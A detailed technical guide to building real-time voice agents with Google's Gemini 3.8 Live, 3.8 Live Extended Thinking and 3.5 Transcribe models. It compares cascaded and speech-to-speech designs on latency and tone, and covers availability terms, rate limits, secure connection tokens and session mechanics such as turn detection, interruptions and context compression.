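# Building voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

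## What Google released and how voice applications are built

A voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation and does jobs for the user, such as booking an appointment or looking up an order. Google sells models that developers use to build voice agents. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026), published on 15 September, describes what developers can make with three of these models. Alisa Fortin is a product manager at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Thor Schaeff is a developer relations engineer there, who helps outside programmers use its products. The post is a launch announcement, so its praise for the models comes from the company that sells them.

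Two of the three models came out that day. Gemini 3.8 Live holds spoken conversations and can carry out tasks without interrupting them. Google (2026) recommends it in its release notes as the default for most voice agents. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking also converses by voice, but can reason longer about a hard request in the background while the conversation continues. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026), a companion post, announced both models. The third model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, only turns speech into text. Google had released it three weeks earlier.

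Schaeff reposted the developer text a day later on DEV, a site for programmers, under the handle thorwebdev (2026). He says the two Live models can, among other things, run other software while the speech continues, take in live images, recognize confirmation codes and claim numbers accurately, and handle more than 97 languages.

Developers build voice agents in two ways. One is a cascade of three models, in which the first transcribes the caller's speech, the second writes an answer, and the third converts the answer to speech. The other is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking are speech-to-speech models, while Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can serve as the first model in a cascade.

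### One request through a cascade

*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Salesforce's research group, shows how to build a cascade and reports how long each part takes. Its worked example is a hospital receptionist, which a caller might ask whether a certain doctor is free on Thursday.

The first delay comes before any of the three models has produced anything useful. The application streams the caller's audio in slices of 20 milliseconds (ms), and a small detector has to determine when the caller has finished a turn, meaning one uninterrupted contribution to the conversation. A pause in mid-sentence looks much like the end of a turn, so the detector waits for a period of silence, which Qiu and colleagues set to 700 ms. Published latency figures often leave out part of the time between the end of the caller's speech and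 the start of the reply. *X-Talk* (2025) describes a research system with the same modular design that waits for 500 ms of silence, but its reported latency excludes that wait.

Next, the speech recognizer delivers a final transcript, and the text model receives it along with the earlier conversation and a list of functions it may use. The model reads and writes in tokens, small units that are often a word or a piece of one. Speech models break audio into tokens too, and Google bills by the token. The text model has no access to the doctor's diary, so instead of an answer it produces a function call, which is a structured request for the application to run a named piece of code and return the result. Here, the code checks the doctor's availability. The application queries the hospital's database and passes the result back to the text model, which then runs again and writes the sentence the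 caller will hear.

The delay for such a request therefore includes two runs of the text model and one database query. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes the baseline order, in which each step starts only after the previous one finishes: transcription, first model run, tool call, second model run, speech.

For a request without a function call, Qiu and colleagues give round figures of 400 ms for recognition, 800 ms for the text model and 400 ms for speech synthesis, or 1,600 ms in all. With streaming, the application sends the first sentence to the synthesizer as soon as the text model finishes it, and prepares the rest while the caller listens. This reduces the total to 900 ms, with 400 ms for recognition, 300 ms for the first sentence of text and 200 ms for synthesizing it.

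Their headline measurement is lower still, at 755 ms. The listed parts are 296 ms to the text model's first token, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for synthesis. These add up to 755 ms, so the measurement excludes recognition and the 700 ms of silence. Even if recognition finishes during the silence, the caller waits nearly a second and a half.

People are used to much shorter waits in conversation. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that, across ten languages, the most common gap between two speakers' turns is between 0 and 200 ms. The paper's own study, mostly from a freight company's AI lab, is useful because it measured the wait at the caller's end of the line. A program played a truck operator negotiating a rate, using 47 recorded lines from one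 speaker, in 77 calls to each of three systems. Two were cascades with the same component models, one built with the open-source framework Pipecat and the other with LiveKit Agents. The third was GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI.

| | Pipecat (cascade) | LiveKit (cascade) | GPT-Live (speech-to-speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer, all responses | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
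| Responses without a function call | 1.81 s | 2.11 s | 2.15 s |
| Responses with a function call | 2.81 s | 3.23 s | 3.07 s |
| Median wait for the first sound of any kind | 2.60 s | 3.07 s | 2.13 s |
| Transcript errors on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |

In the two cascades, speech recognition took about 230 ms but rarely delayed the reply, because it almost always finished before the detector decided that the turn had ended. The text model took nearly 700 ms to begin its reply. A function call added a second or slightly more, and about two thirds of the cascades' responses included one. LiveKit took half a second longer than Pipecat because its audio went through a cloud server, while Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test program.

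### The same request through one model

A speech-to-speech model takes the hospital caller's audio directly and replies in audio, so the caller doesn't have to wait for a finished transcript or for a separate synthesizer to start. But it still takes time to detect that the caller has stopped talking, and the hospital's database is no faster than before.

A single speech model can start generating a reply much sooner than a two-model chain, but the user may still wait a long time for audio. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-Omni, a small speech model, with a recognizer feeding a text model of similar size on the same type of hardware. Over 100 spoken queries, the speech model produced its first token within about 40 ms in 90% of cases, and the two-model chain within about 800 ms. When Qiu and colleagues ran the same speech model, however, about 13 seconds passed before any audio came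 out, because its voice component needed roughly two seconds of computing for each second of speech. They timed its successor, Qwen3-Omni, at 702 ms through a cloud service, so a well-run speech-to-speech model can be quick.

In the freight calls, GPT-Live's speed advantage nearly vanished. Its median answer came 171 ms sooner than Pipecat's, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, and Pipecat was faster on responses without a function call. GPT-Live also used functions in only a third of its responses, which lowered its overall median. OpenAI advertises a latency of 0.8 seconds for the model, and the model's own timestamps match that figure. Most of the remaining wait, about 1.4 seconds, was the time the audio took to travel through the network and OpenAI's service, which those timestamps leave out. Pipecat's audio made no comparable trip. A production phone line would narrow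 Pipecat's lead on responses without a function call, but it's hard to see the big speed gain that people expect from removing the separate stages in these results.

GPT-Live did start speaking almost half a second sooner than Pipecat. It often opened with a filler, such as "let me check", and sometimes kept using fillers while a function ran. Google has taken a similar approach, which spares the caller a silent wait but doesn't make the database faster. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the launch as an attempt to address latency and reports that function calls run in the background while the conversation continues.

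"Speech-to-speech" also covers more than one internal design. Most of the open models that Qiu and colleagues surveyed are text models trained together with a speech encoder for input and a speech decoder for output, and they still reason in text. A few, such as Moshi, work in speech tokens throughout, and the tutorial rates their reasoning as weaker than that of text models.

### Tone of voice

The other argument for a single model is that a transcript leaves out information carried by prosody, which is the pitch, tempo, loudness and voice quality of speech. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025) explains that prosody can mark a sentence as a question, carry emotion, or signal that a speaker is about to finish, and that much of this is lost in writing.

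A cascade loses the caller's tone at the first handover, when speech is converted to text. If the hospital offers Thursday at seven in the morning and the caller says "that's fine" with an audible sigh, the text model receives the same words as it would from a delighted caller, and it will book the slot. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of voice systems, includes similar cases, such as fear behind neutral words or reluctance behind a spoken yes. The synthesizer at the other end also has only text to work from when setting the tone of the reply.

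A speech-to-speech model receives the caller's sigh but may not act on it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) examined how audio language models handle speaking style and found that they pick up the information but often don't use it in their answers. In March, Google's Fortin and Schaeff (2026) wrote in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that the new model recognized pitch and pace better than its predecessor. A model needs to recognize pitch to answer a reluctant caller well, but the research suggests that recognition isn't enough. Developers who choose a speech-to-speech model because it can hear tone should test how it replies to the same words spoken in different moods.

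### What the cascade keeps

Cascades are still used because they are easier to inspect and change. An example from the freight study shows why inspection is useful. In a recording, a truck operator says in Spanish, "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". Among the replies that revealed which figure the agent was using, the cascades used 18,000 in 11 of 12, while GPT-Live used the correct 18,500 in all 7.

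That counts against the cascades, but Popoca Moran and colleagues could find the cause by reading the transcripts. The recognizer had dropped the "five hundred", and the text model had worked correctly from the faulty text. A developer who knows this can change the recognizer or have the agent repeat every amount back before agreeing to it. GPT-Live also supplies a transcript, but developers can't observe or tune its internal stages. If it had misheard the price, they would mostly have had to guess why.

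Each part of a cascade can also be replaced separately. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) attributes the cascade's use in most practical spoken dialogue systems to this modularity, but identifies accumulated delay as its basic weakness. In the Salesforce tutorial, the text model can be switched by changing a web address and an access key, and the researchers did this to run the same agent on an OpenAI model and on an open model on their own hardware. A hospital could switch to a speech recognizer that transcribes drug names more accurately without changing the other parts.

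Qiu and colleagues add that a cascade can run entirely on an organization's own machines, which they could not achieve at conversational speed with a speech-to-speech model in March 2026. Their own build uses outside providers, Deepgram for speech recognition and ElevenLabs for the voice, so it doesn't fully demonstrate this, but the design allows it. That could be reason enough for a hospital to choose a cascade if it is not allowed to send patient recordings elsewhere.

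### Google's releases in 2026

Google has released components for both designs this year. The first, on 26 March, was a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a speech-to-speech model for conversation and the direct predecessor of 3.8 Live. Gemini 3.5 Live Translate followed on 9 June (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate enables realistic translation*). It is also a speech-to-speech model, but it works as an interpreter rather than an agent. According to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page, it translates across more than 70 languages and keeps the speaker's intonation and pacing.

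Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on 26 August, in one version for live audio and another for recordings. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists voice agents among the model's uses, along with captioning and the analysis of finished calls. The two 3.8 Live models followed on 15 September. According to its release notes, Google released two text-to-speech models on 22 September, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper, faster Flash-Lite TTS. Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced them on the company blog the next day, in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. Google's notes recommend Flash-Lite TTS for "real-time voice agent cascades".

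A developer can now buy a complete cascade from Google, with the live version of 3.5 Transcribe at the front, a Gemini text model in the middle and Flash-Lite TTS at the end, or use 3.8 Live for the whole conversation. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* explains that a live agent accepts audio, video, images and text and can call functions, whereas live transcription accepts audio and returns text. In the cascade, the text model therefore makes every function call and decides what to say.

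## Where the models are available and on what terms

Google offers the models through two services, the Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). The Gemini API is Google's general interface for developers, who use the AI Studio website to create access keys, try out models and look up their limits. The Agent Platform is part of Google Cloud, the company's cloud computing business, and adds controls that larger organizations often need. A model can be on only one service, or on both at different release stages. Google offers a model in preview so that developers can try it early, and makes it generally available (GA) when it considers the model ready for production.

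Most of the models connect through the Live API, which keeps a two-way stream of audio, video and text open between an application and a model. Only the version of 3.5 Transcribe for recordings doesn't, because it takes a whole file in one ordinary request. The table's Gemini API column is based on Google's changelog. The Agent Platform column is based on Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, as it stood on 10 November, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*.

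| Model | Connection | Gemini API | Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Live API | `gemini-3.8-live`, GA | `gemini-3.8-live`, GA |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Live API | `gemini-3.8-live-extended-thinking`, GA | not listed |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, for recordings | ordinary request | `gemini-3.5-transcribe`, GA | `gemini-3.5-transcribe-preview`, preview |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, for live audio | Live API | `gemini-3.5-transcribe-live`, GA | `gemini-3.5-transcribe-live-preview`, preview |

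Gemini 3.5 Transcribe is generally available through the Gemini API but still in preview on the Agent Platform, which serves it under separate names ending in "-preview". A developer who moves from the Gemini API to the Agent Platform has to change the model name in the code and accept preview terms. On the Agent Platform, Google Cloud also labels most of the model's languages experimental, along with features such as telling speakers apart.

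### Regions and languages

Customers often choose the Agent Platform because they can control where Google processes their data, but the available regions differ by model. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists seven American and six European regions for an earlier voice model, with data residency and customer-managed encryption keys. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe launched on the platform with only a "global" location, and Google Cloud described regional support as "coming soon". A hospital that has to keep patient recordings in Europe couldn't use it on those terms. The hospital should also check the regions for 3.8 Live before building anything, because general availability doesn't guarantee support in a particular region.

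The published language counts differ too. Google Cloud lists 24 languages for the Live API, while Schaeff's launch post gives more than 97 for the new models. Documentation for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building mobile and web apps, accounts for part of the gap. It lists 24 languages for all the audio models and another 55 for the 3.x generation. The total of 79 is still short of 97, so a developer who needs a less common language should test it.

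### The free tier and customers' audio

New Gemini API accounts start on a free tier, which gives access to certain models up to fixed limits. Google lists a Live API model, 3.5 Live Translate, as free on this tier.

Google says in its comparison of plans that it uses content from the free plan, but not the paid plan, to improve its products, which matters a great deal for voice applications. According to a copy of the billing page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks software changes, developers who want their prompts and responses excluded should link a billing account.

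In a voice agent, that content is the callers' speech. If a hospital tests its automated receptionist with real patients on the free tier, Google may use the recordings for product development. The hospital could instead test with invented cases read by staff, or link a billing account before the first real call. On the paid plan, Google promises only not to use the content to improve its products, so the hospital would still need to find out how long Google keeps the audio and who can see it.

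Google monitors use for abuse and can act against a whole Google Cloud project, which is a risk for companies that serve many customers from one project. Since 11 November, developers have been able to label requests with an anonymized user ID so that Google can trace a violation to one person, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The labels work for ordinary Gemini requests, including transcribing a recording, but the notes do not list Live API sessions among the supported calls.

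### How many calls at once

The Gemini API limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. The limits apply to a whole project, so creating more keys doesn't raise them. They depend on the project's usage tier, which rises automatically with spending on any Google Cloud service. Google's page on rate limits, as of 2 October, gives these terms:

| Tier | How a project qualifies | Billing cap | Spending limit per 10 minutes |
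|---|---|---|---|
| Free | active project or free trial | none given | none given |
| 1 | linked billing account | $250 | $10 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 | $50 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $200 |

The ten-minute limits don't apply to every account. Where they do, a sudden rush of callers can trigger one on an otherwise quiet day, and Google then returns an error until spending falls. Requests from prepaid accounts return a "payment required" error once the credit runs out, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. Retrying won't help, so Google advises adding credit or switching on automatic top-ups.

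The most important limit for a phone line is how many sessions can be open at once. Google used to publish its Gemini API limits, but now shows developers their current limits only in AI Studio. In July 2025, its public table listed three sessions for Gemini 2.5 Flash Live on the free tier. A reply to batman2212 in the Google developer forum thread *Multimodal API rate limits* gave 50 sessions for Tier 1 and 1,000 for Tier 2. These figures are for older models and may no longer hold.

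The lack of a published limit on concurrent sessions makes planning hard. In another forum thread, *Official concurrent session / RPS limits for Gemini Live API*, a developer whose telephone system handles more than 10,000 simultaneous calls asked for the official limit after finding only figures from chatbots. The developer had opened ten test sessions without errors, but that is little evidence that the API could handle 10,000.

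For the Agent Platform, Firebase lists limits of 1,000 simultaneous sessions and 4 million tokens a minute per project, an average of 4,000 tokens a minute per session at full load. A developer with 10,000 simultaneous calls would need ten times that session limit. On the Gemini API, developers can request higher limits, but Google doesn't promise to grant them or to provide the capacity described in its stated limits.

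### Connecting without exposing the key

An application identifies itself to the Gemini API with a secret key, and Google bills the key's owner no matter who uses it. The key is safe on a server but easy to extract from a web page or phone app. Google's basic WebSocket example (a WebSocket is a connection that stays open in both directions) puts the key in the connection URL, where any user could read it if the code ran in a browser.

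Relaying all the audio through the developer's own server would keep the key secret, but it adds a stop to every exchange. Google's alternative is an ephemeral token, a temporary pass that lets the app connect to Google directly:

1. The app asks the developer's server for permission to start a session.
2. The server, which holds the key, requests a token from Google. In Google's example the token works once, expires after 30 minutes, and allows only one named model with fixed settings.
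3. The server sends the token to the app.
4. The app opens its connection to Google with the token, and the audio no longer passes through the developer's server.

A thief who copies an unused token gets at most one session, with the model and settings that the developer chose. This protection depends on the server checking who is asking for a token, because otherwise an attacker can keep requesting new ones. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google's instructions for tokens moved from the alpha version of the interface to the beta on 23 July.

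### What the partner platforms do

A developer who connects directly to the Live API also has to handle the audio. The application must record from the microphone, convert the signal to uncompressed audio at 16,000 samples a second, send it in small chunks and play back the reply, which arrives at 24,000 samples a second. It must also stop playback when the caller interrupts and recover when a mobile connection drops.

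Google names Agora, Fishjam, LiveKit, Pipecat, Vercel and Vision Agents as platforms that can manage this streaming for the developer. Google Cloud says its partners have also connected the Live API to WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and which handles unreliable networks better than a plain WebSocket. LangChain, a framework for organizing an agent's model calls and tools, helps more with the agent's logic than with streaming audio.

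Google Cloud publishes a reference design that combines LiveKit with Google's Agent Development Kit. In this design, one agent answers the caller and passes the request to a specialist agent, such as one for booking flights or hotels. The developer still has to write the booking functions and decide what each agent may do.

With a partner platform, audio may pass through another company's servers, which adds a second set of data terms and sometimes a delay, as LiveKit's cloud server did in the freight calls. A partner platform is probably still worth using for a small team that has never built a calling app.

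### What general availability promises

The Live API became generally available on Google Cloud in December 2025. Blanc-paques (2025), in *Gemini Live API Now GA on Vertex AI*, offered customers "the stability and performance required for your most demanding workflows". The model used for that launch, `gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio`, is listed for retirement on 13 December 2026, a year and a day after its release. Google Cloud's overview still labeled it "Recommended" on 10 November 2026. Retirement dates can change. In September, Google Cloud postponed an image model's retirement by more than five months.

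Models can stay in the Gemini API for a much shorter time. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model, generally available on 13 August and released its successor, 3.8 Flash, on 2 September. On 8 October, eight weeks after 3.7 Flash became generally available, Google deprecated it and began sending all requests for it to 3.8 Flash. But Google Cloud still listed 3.7 Flash as a supported model on the Agent Platform on 16 November.

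Gemini 4 Argon is another example. It became generally available on 13 October, and from 15 December Google will send requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog, warns that Carbon can use more tokens on reasoning, making answers slower and more expensive.

In the Gemini API, general availability means that Google considers a model ready for production, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will still be available next quarter. Developers usually specify an exact model name in their code to guard against unexpected changes, but this did not keep anyone on 3.7 Flash. Rerouting requests to a replacement model keeps a phone line working, but the replacement may phrase things differently or call functions at different times, so developers need a set of test calls they can rerun at short notice.

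On 9 December 2025, Google shut down two earlier Live models in the Gemini API rather than rerouting them. In *Has `gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview` been deprecated?*, a developer named Hughes reports receiving an email about one of them on 14 October but not finding the shutdown in the changelog or on the deprecations page. The email gave eight weeks' notice, which is reasonable if it reaches someone who maintains the application.

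*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced Gemini 4 Live, the successor to Gemini 3.8 Live, on 2 December, eleven weeks after 3.8 Live was released. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the new model was also going into the Gemini app and Google Search. Developers can use it in the Gemini API as `gemini-4-live`. It replaces both 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking with a single model that has a setting for how much it reasons. According to Google's notes on Releasebot, it starts speaking more than three times faster than 3.8 Live at the lowest setting, costs the same per token and has higher rate limits on paid tiers.

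As of 3 December, those notes listed no retirement date for either 3.8 Live model. Google has not announced a successor to 3.5 Transcribe and was still adding features to it in November. But Google retired 3.7 Flash and Argon quickly, so anyone starting a new voice agent on the Gemini API should try `gemini-4-live` first, and teams already using 3.8 Live should start testing the new model before Google sets a retirement date.

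## How a live voice session works

A session is one open connection to the Live API and the conversation history it holds. An application opens one when a call begins, streams the caller's audio to Google, plays the speech that comes back, and closes the session when the caller hangs up.

### Opening the connection

The application opens a WebSocket connection to Google and authenticates with its API key or an ephemeral token. It then sends a setup message that names the model and fixes the session's settings. The simplest setup in Google's *Live API capabilities guide* has only two entries, the model name `gemini-3.8-live` and a request for audio replies. Developers usually add a voice, a list of functions, and system instructions, which are standing directions about the agent's role and tone.

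3.8 Live replies only in audio, but developers can turn on transcription of the model's speech, the caller's speech or both. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API plugin* describes a popular design called a "half-cascade", in which a Live model listens to the caller and writes text for another company's synthesizer to speak. This doesn't work with models that produce audio natively, such as 3.8 Live, so a company that wants its own voice has to get it from Google. On the Agent Platform, Google Cloud offers 30 prebuilt voices and can replicate a custom voice for a session.

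### Audio and image formats

| Content | Format | Rate | Data per second, before encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's speech | 16-bit PCM | 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz) | 32,000 bytes |
| Model's speech | 16-bit PCM | 24,000 samples a second (24 kHz) | 48,000 bytes |
| Camera images | separate stills, such as JPEG or PNG | at most 1 a second | varies with the image |

PCM, or pulse-code modulation, stores sound as a series of measurements of the sound wave. In 16-bit PCM, each measurement is a two-byte whole number with 65,536 possible values. Google expects the bytes in "little-endian" order, with the less significant byte first, so an application that swaps them will send noise.

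Raw PCM has no header, so the application labels each piece of audio with its sample rate. The Live API converts audio at other rates to 16 kHz, so it can handle ordinary phone lines, which usually carry 8 kHz audio, as long as the label is correct. Replies always come back at 24 kHz, and playing them at 16 kHz makes the agent sound slow and deep.

Google recommends sending audio in 100 ms chunks for live transcription, which uses the same type of connection. At 16 kHz, each chunk is 3,200 bytes. The messages are in JSON, a text format, so the application has to encode the audio as text, which makes it about a third larger. The upload is roughly 340 kilobits a second, which most home and mobile connections can handle.

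A server message can contain several parts at once, such as a piece of audio and the matching transcript. Google warns developers to process every part, because code that reads only the first will lose audio or text. Other messages indicate that the model has finished its turn or how many tokens the session has used.

### Two ways to send content

The application sends the caller's audio with the `send_realtime_input` command, which also accepts camera images and text. The server processes this input as quickly as it can and uses the audio to determine when the model should reply. To keep this fast, Google doesn't guarantee that inputs stay in order, so text sent while the caller is speaking may enter the conversation before or after the speech.

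The other command, `send_client_content`, adds messages to the history in strict order and marks each one as coming from the user or the model. It suits information whose order matters, such as the record of an earlier call. For a long history, Google recommends sending one summary instead of every turn, which leaves more room for the new conversation.

Each `send_client_content` message can include a `turn_complete` flag. If the flag is false, the turn stays open and the application can add more before the model answers. If it is true, the model stops anything it was saying and answers at once. Suppose the hospital's application finds a caller's record while the receptionist agent is greeting the caller. Sending the record with `turn_complete=true` will cut off the greeting. Sending it with `turn_complete=false` adds the record to the history, and the agent can use it in the next reply.

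Developers can use this command throughout a session with 3.8 Live. The previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, initially rejected such messages after its first turn, as LiveKit reported in June. This broke LiveKit's method of handing a caller from one agent to another, because the new agent's instructions never reached the model. Google listed "full session client content updates" as a feature of 3.8 Live at its release, and its current guide lists them for the older model as well.

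An application can change the system instructions during a call only on the Agent Platform, according to Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, a July guide for Firebase developers. The application sends the new instructions as a message with the role "system", and they apply for the rest of the session.

### Deciding when the caller has finished

The Live API offers three arrangements for voice activity detection (VAD), the job of deciding when the caller starts and stops speaking.

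| | Start of speech | End of speech | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Google's server | Google's server, after a silence | a wait after every turn |
| Hybrid | Google's server | the application, with the server as a fallback | cutting callers off |
| Push-to-talk (manual) | the application | the application | losing the first or last words |

Automatic VAD is the default. The server waits for about 800 ms of silence before it ends a turn, slightly longer than the 700 ms in the Salesforce tutorial. Developers can change this period and adjust the detector's sensitivity to the start and end of speech. They can also set how much audio the server includes from just before the detected start, since people have often begun their first syllable by the time a detector reacts.

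Google recommends waiting for 500 to 800 ms of silence before ending a turn. At 100 or 200 ms, the server treats a pause for breath as the end of a turn and sends sentence fragments to the model, which makes the transcript and the answer worse. At 2,000 ms or more, callers notice the delay. However, the sample configuration in the same guide sets the silence to 100 ms, so a developer who copies it will get an agent that interrupts people who pause to think.

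When a caller mutes the microphone, the server stops receiving audio and may leave the caller's last words unprocessed. If the stream pauses for more than a second, the application should send an `audioStreamEnd` message so that the server processes the audio it has already received. The application can start sending audio again at any time.

Hybrid VAD uses the same message to shorten the wait. The server still detects the start of speech, but a second detector on the caller's device monitors for the end. When it detects that the caller has finished, the application sends `audioStreamEnd` and the server closes the turn immediately. If the local detector misses the end, the server's silence rule still applies.

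Google calls this "zero-latency turn finalization", but the local detector also has to wait for silence. If it waits for 500 ms, the reply can start about 300 ms sooner than with the default setting, which is a worthwhile gain. With a much shorter wait, the detector will start cutting people off.

In manual mode, the developer turns off automatic detection and the application marks the start and end of each turn with `activityStart` and `activityEnd`. This suits a push-to-talk button, where the user marks the turn by pressing and releasing it. It also suits developers who want to use their own speech detector, but the server no longer adds audio from before the start of speech, and it acts on the end signal immediately. Google advises these developers to wait for at least 500 ms of silence before sending `activityEnd`.

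LiveKit offers its own turn-detection model for use with the manual arrangement. This model requires a separate streaming speech recognizer alongside the Live model, so to get better timing, the developer has to run part of a cascade and pay another supplier.

### When the caller interrupts

With automatic voice activity detection (VAD), users can interrupt the model. When the server detects speech during a reply, it stops generating, discards anything it hasn't sent, and cancels any function calls still waiting for a result. It then sends the application a message marked `interrupted`.

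When the caller interrupts, the application must stop playback and clear any queued audio. Audio can reach the caller's device faster than the device plays it, so several seconds of speech may still be waiting in the queue. If the application doesn't clear it, the agent will keep talking over the caller even though the model has already stopped.

The queue also affects the conversation history, because the server keeps everything it has sent to the application, whether or not the caller heard it. Suppose the hospital's agent is saying, "Thursday at nine is free, but you'll need to bring your referral letter", and the caller interrupts after "free" to accept. If the whole sentence had already arrived, the history includes the warning about the letter, so the model may not repeat it. An application that tracks how much audio it has played could add a correction with `send_client_content`, but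 it's simpler to have the agent confirm important conditions at the end of the call.

Noise can also cut off a reply, because a cough, a television or the agent's own voice coming back through the microphone may count as speech. Lowering the sensitivity to the start of speech should reduce these false interruptions, but the agent may then be slower to detect a quiet caller. Echo cancellation deals with the agent's own voice more directly.

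### Switching languages

Gemini 3.8 Live detects the caller's language and can change languages during a conversation, so a Spanish speaker who hears an English greeting can answer in Spanish. Google's Live API guide lists 99 supported languages, but it counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and does the same for Brazilian and European Portuguese. Merging each pair gives 97, the number in Google's launch material.

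Developers can't set a language code for the model's speech. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026), a guide to building telephone helplines, suggests using the system instructions to limit which languages the model speaks. A clinic with staff for only English and Spanish could tell the model to use those two. But an instruction is less reliable than a fixed setting, so the clinic should test it with callers who have strong accents and callers who mix languages in a sentence.

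### What the model can see

The Live API takes video as a series of still images, for which Google recommends a size of 768 by 768 pixels. The application can send at most one image a second, which Google says makes the API unsuitable for uses that involve fast-changing video, such as commentary on high-speed sports. That rate should be enough for a caller who holds a letter up to the camera or shows which light is blinking on a router.

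A developer can set the media resolution, which controls how many tokens the model uses for each frame. A lower setting uses fewer tokens but loses detail that the model may need to read small print, such as on a medicine label. The setting does not affect audio.

Sending fewer frames is another way to save. By default, LiveKit sends one frame a second while the user is speaking and one every three seconds the rest of the time. This suits support calls because people tend to talk about what they are showing, but the slower rate could miss something that happens while the caller silently follows instructions.

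### Reacting to tone, and staying silent

Earlier Live models had two optional settings that affected how natural a conversation felt. Affective dialog adapted the reply's style to the caller's tone. Proactive audio let the model ignore speech that wasn't meant for it, such as a parent's words to a child during the call.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether affective dialog and proactive audio work on 3.8 Live. Google Cloud lists both as features of the model on the Agent Platform. According to Digital Matters, Google's model card for the Gemini API lists affective dialog as removed and proactive audio as permanently on, with an error if a developer tries to switch it off. The general Live API guide still explains how to enable both, but its instructions aren't specific to 3.8 Live.

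The model card is probably the better guide for the Gemini API, because it describes how this model responds to the settings. Developers using that API should leave affective dialog out of the setup message and not try to disable proactive audio. On the Agent Platform, they should test both settings. 3.8 Live may still respond to tone, but developers no longer have a setting to control this.

Permanent proactive audio also means that the model may stay silent by design when it treats a remark as irrelevant. An application that expects a reply to everything it hears could then wait forever. The model may also wrongly ignore a real question that a caller mumbled. A simple timer that prompts the agent to ask whether the caller is still there would cover both cases.

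### How long a session can last

The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Digital Matters lists it as 131,072 tokens for 3.8 Live, the same figure that Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* gives for the predecessor. Google often writes this as "128k".

Without special measures, Google limits a session to 15 minutes with audio alone and 2 minutes with audio and video. Its Firebase guide attributes these limits to the size of the context window, and gives rates of 25 tokens a second for audio and 258 for video. The numbers don't fit together:

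| | Audio only | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per second | 25 | 25 + 258 = 283 |
| Time to fill 131,072 tokens | 87 minutes | 7 minutes 43 seconds |
| Google's limit | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Tokens per second needed to fill the window by then | 146 | 1,092 |

The model's own speech also uses tokens, but not enough to explain the gap. Even if the model talked without a break and its speech used tokens at the same rate, an audio-only session would last about 44 minutes. For video, outdated token rates may explain part of the gap. The guide is older than 3.8 Live, and LiveKit notes that Gemini 3 models use more tokens per frame by default than the 2.5 models did. The 15-minute audio limit looks like a separate cap. Developers should plan around the stated limits, because the server ends a session that exceeds them.

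### Keeping a long call going

Developers can get past these limits by turning on context window compression in the setup message. When the history reaches a certain size, the server discards or summarizes the oldest turns but always keeps the system instructions. Google's *Session management with Live API* says sessions can run for an unlimited time with compression on.

By default, Google starts compressing the session history when it fills 80% of the context window, or about 105,000 tokens, and cuts it to half that size. At the stated rates, the remaining 52,000 tokens hold about 35 minutes of a caller's audio, or 3 minutes of audio and video. An agent that answers calls for a hospital will rarely need more than 35 minutes of audio, but one that guides someone through a repair by camera could lose the video of the machine from before it was opened.

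Developers can choose smaller numbers. Google's sample code for Firebase, for example, starts compressing at 10,000 tokens and keeps 2,000, which is 80 seconds of audio. With these settings, the agent could ask again, a few minutes into a call, for a name and date of birth that the caller gave at the start. If the agent needs to remember such details, the application should store them and add them back to the history.

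Google closes each WebSocket connection after about 10 minutes, even with compression on and before an audio session reaches its 15-minute limit. Any call that might last longer than 10 minutes also needs session resumption. These rules come from guides that Google wrote before it released 3.8 Live, but its current guide still tells developers to use session management for longer calls.

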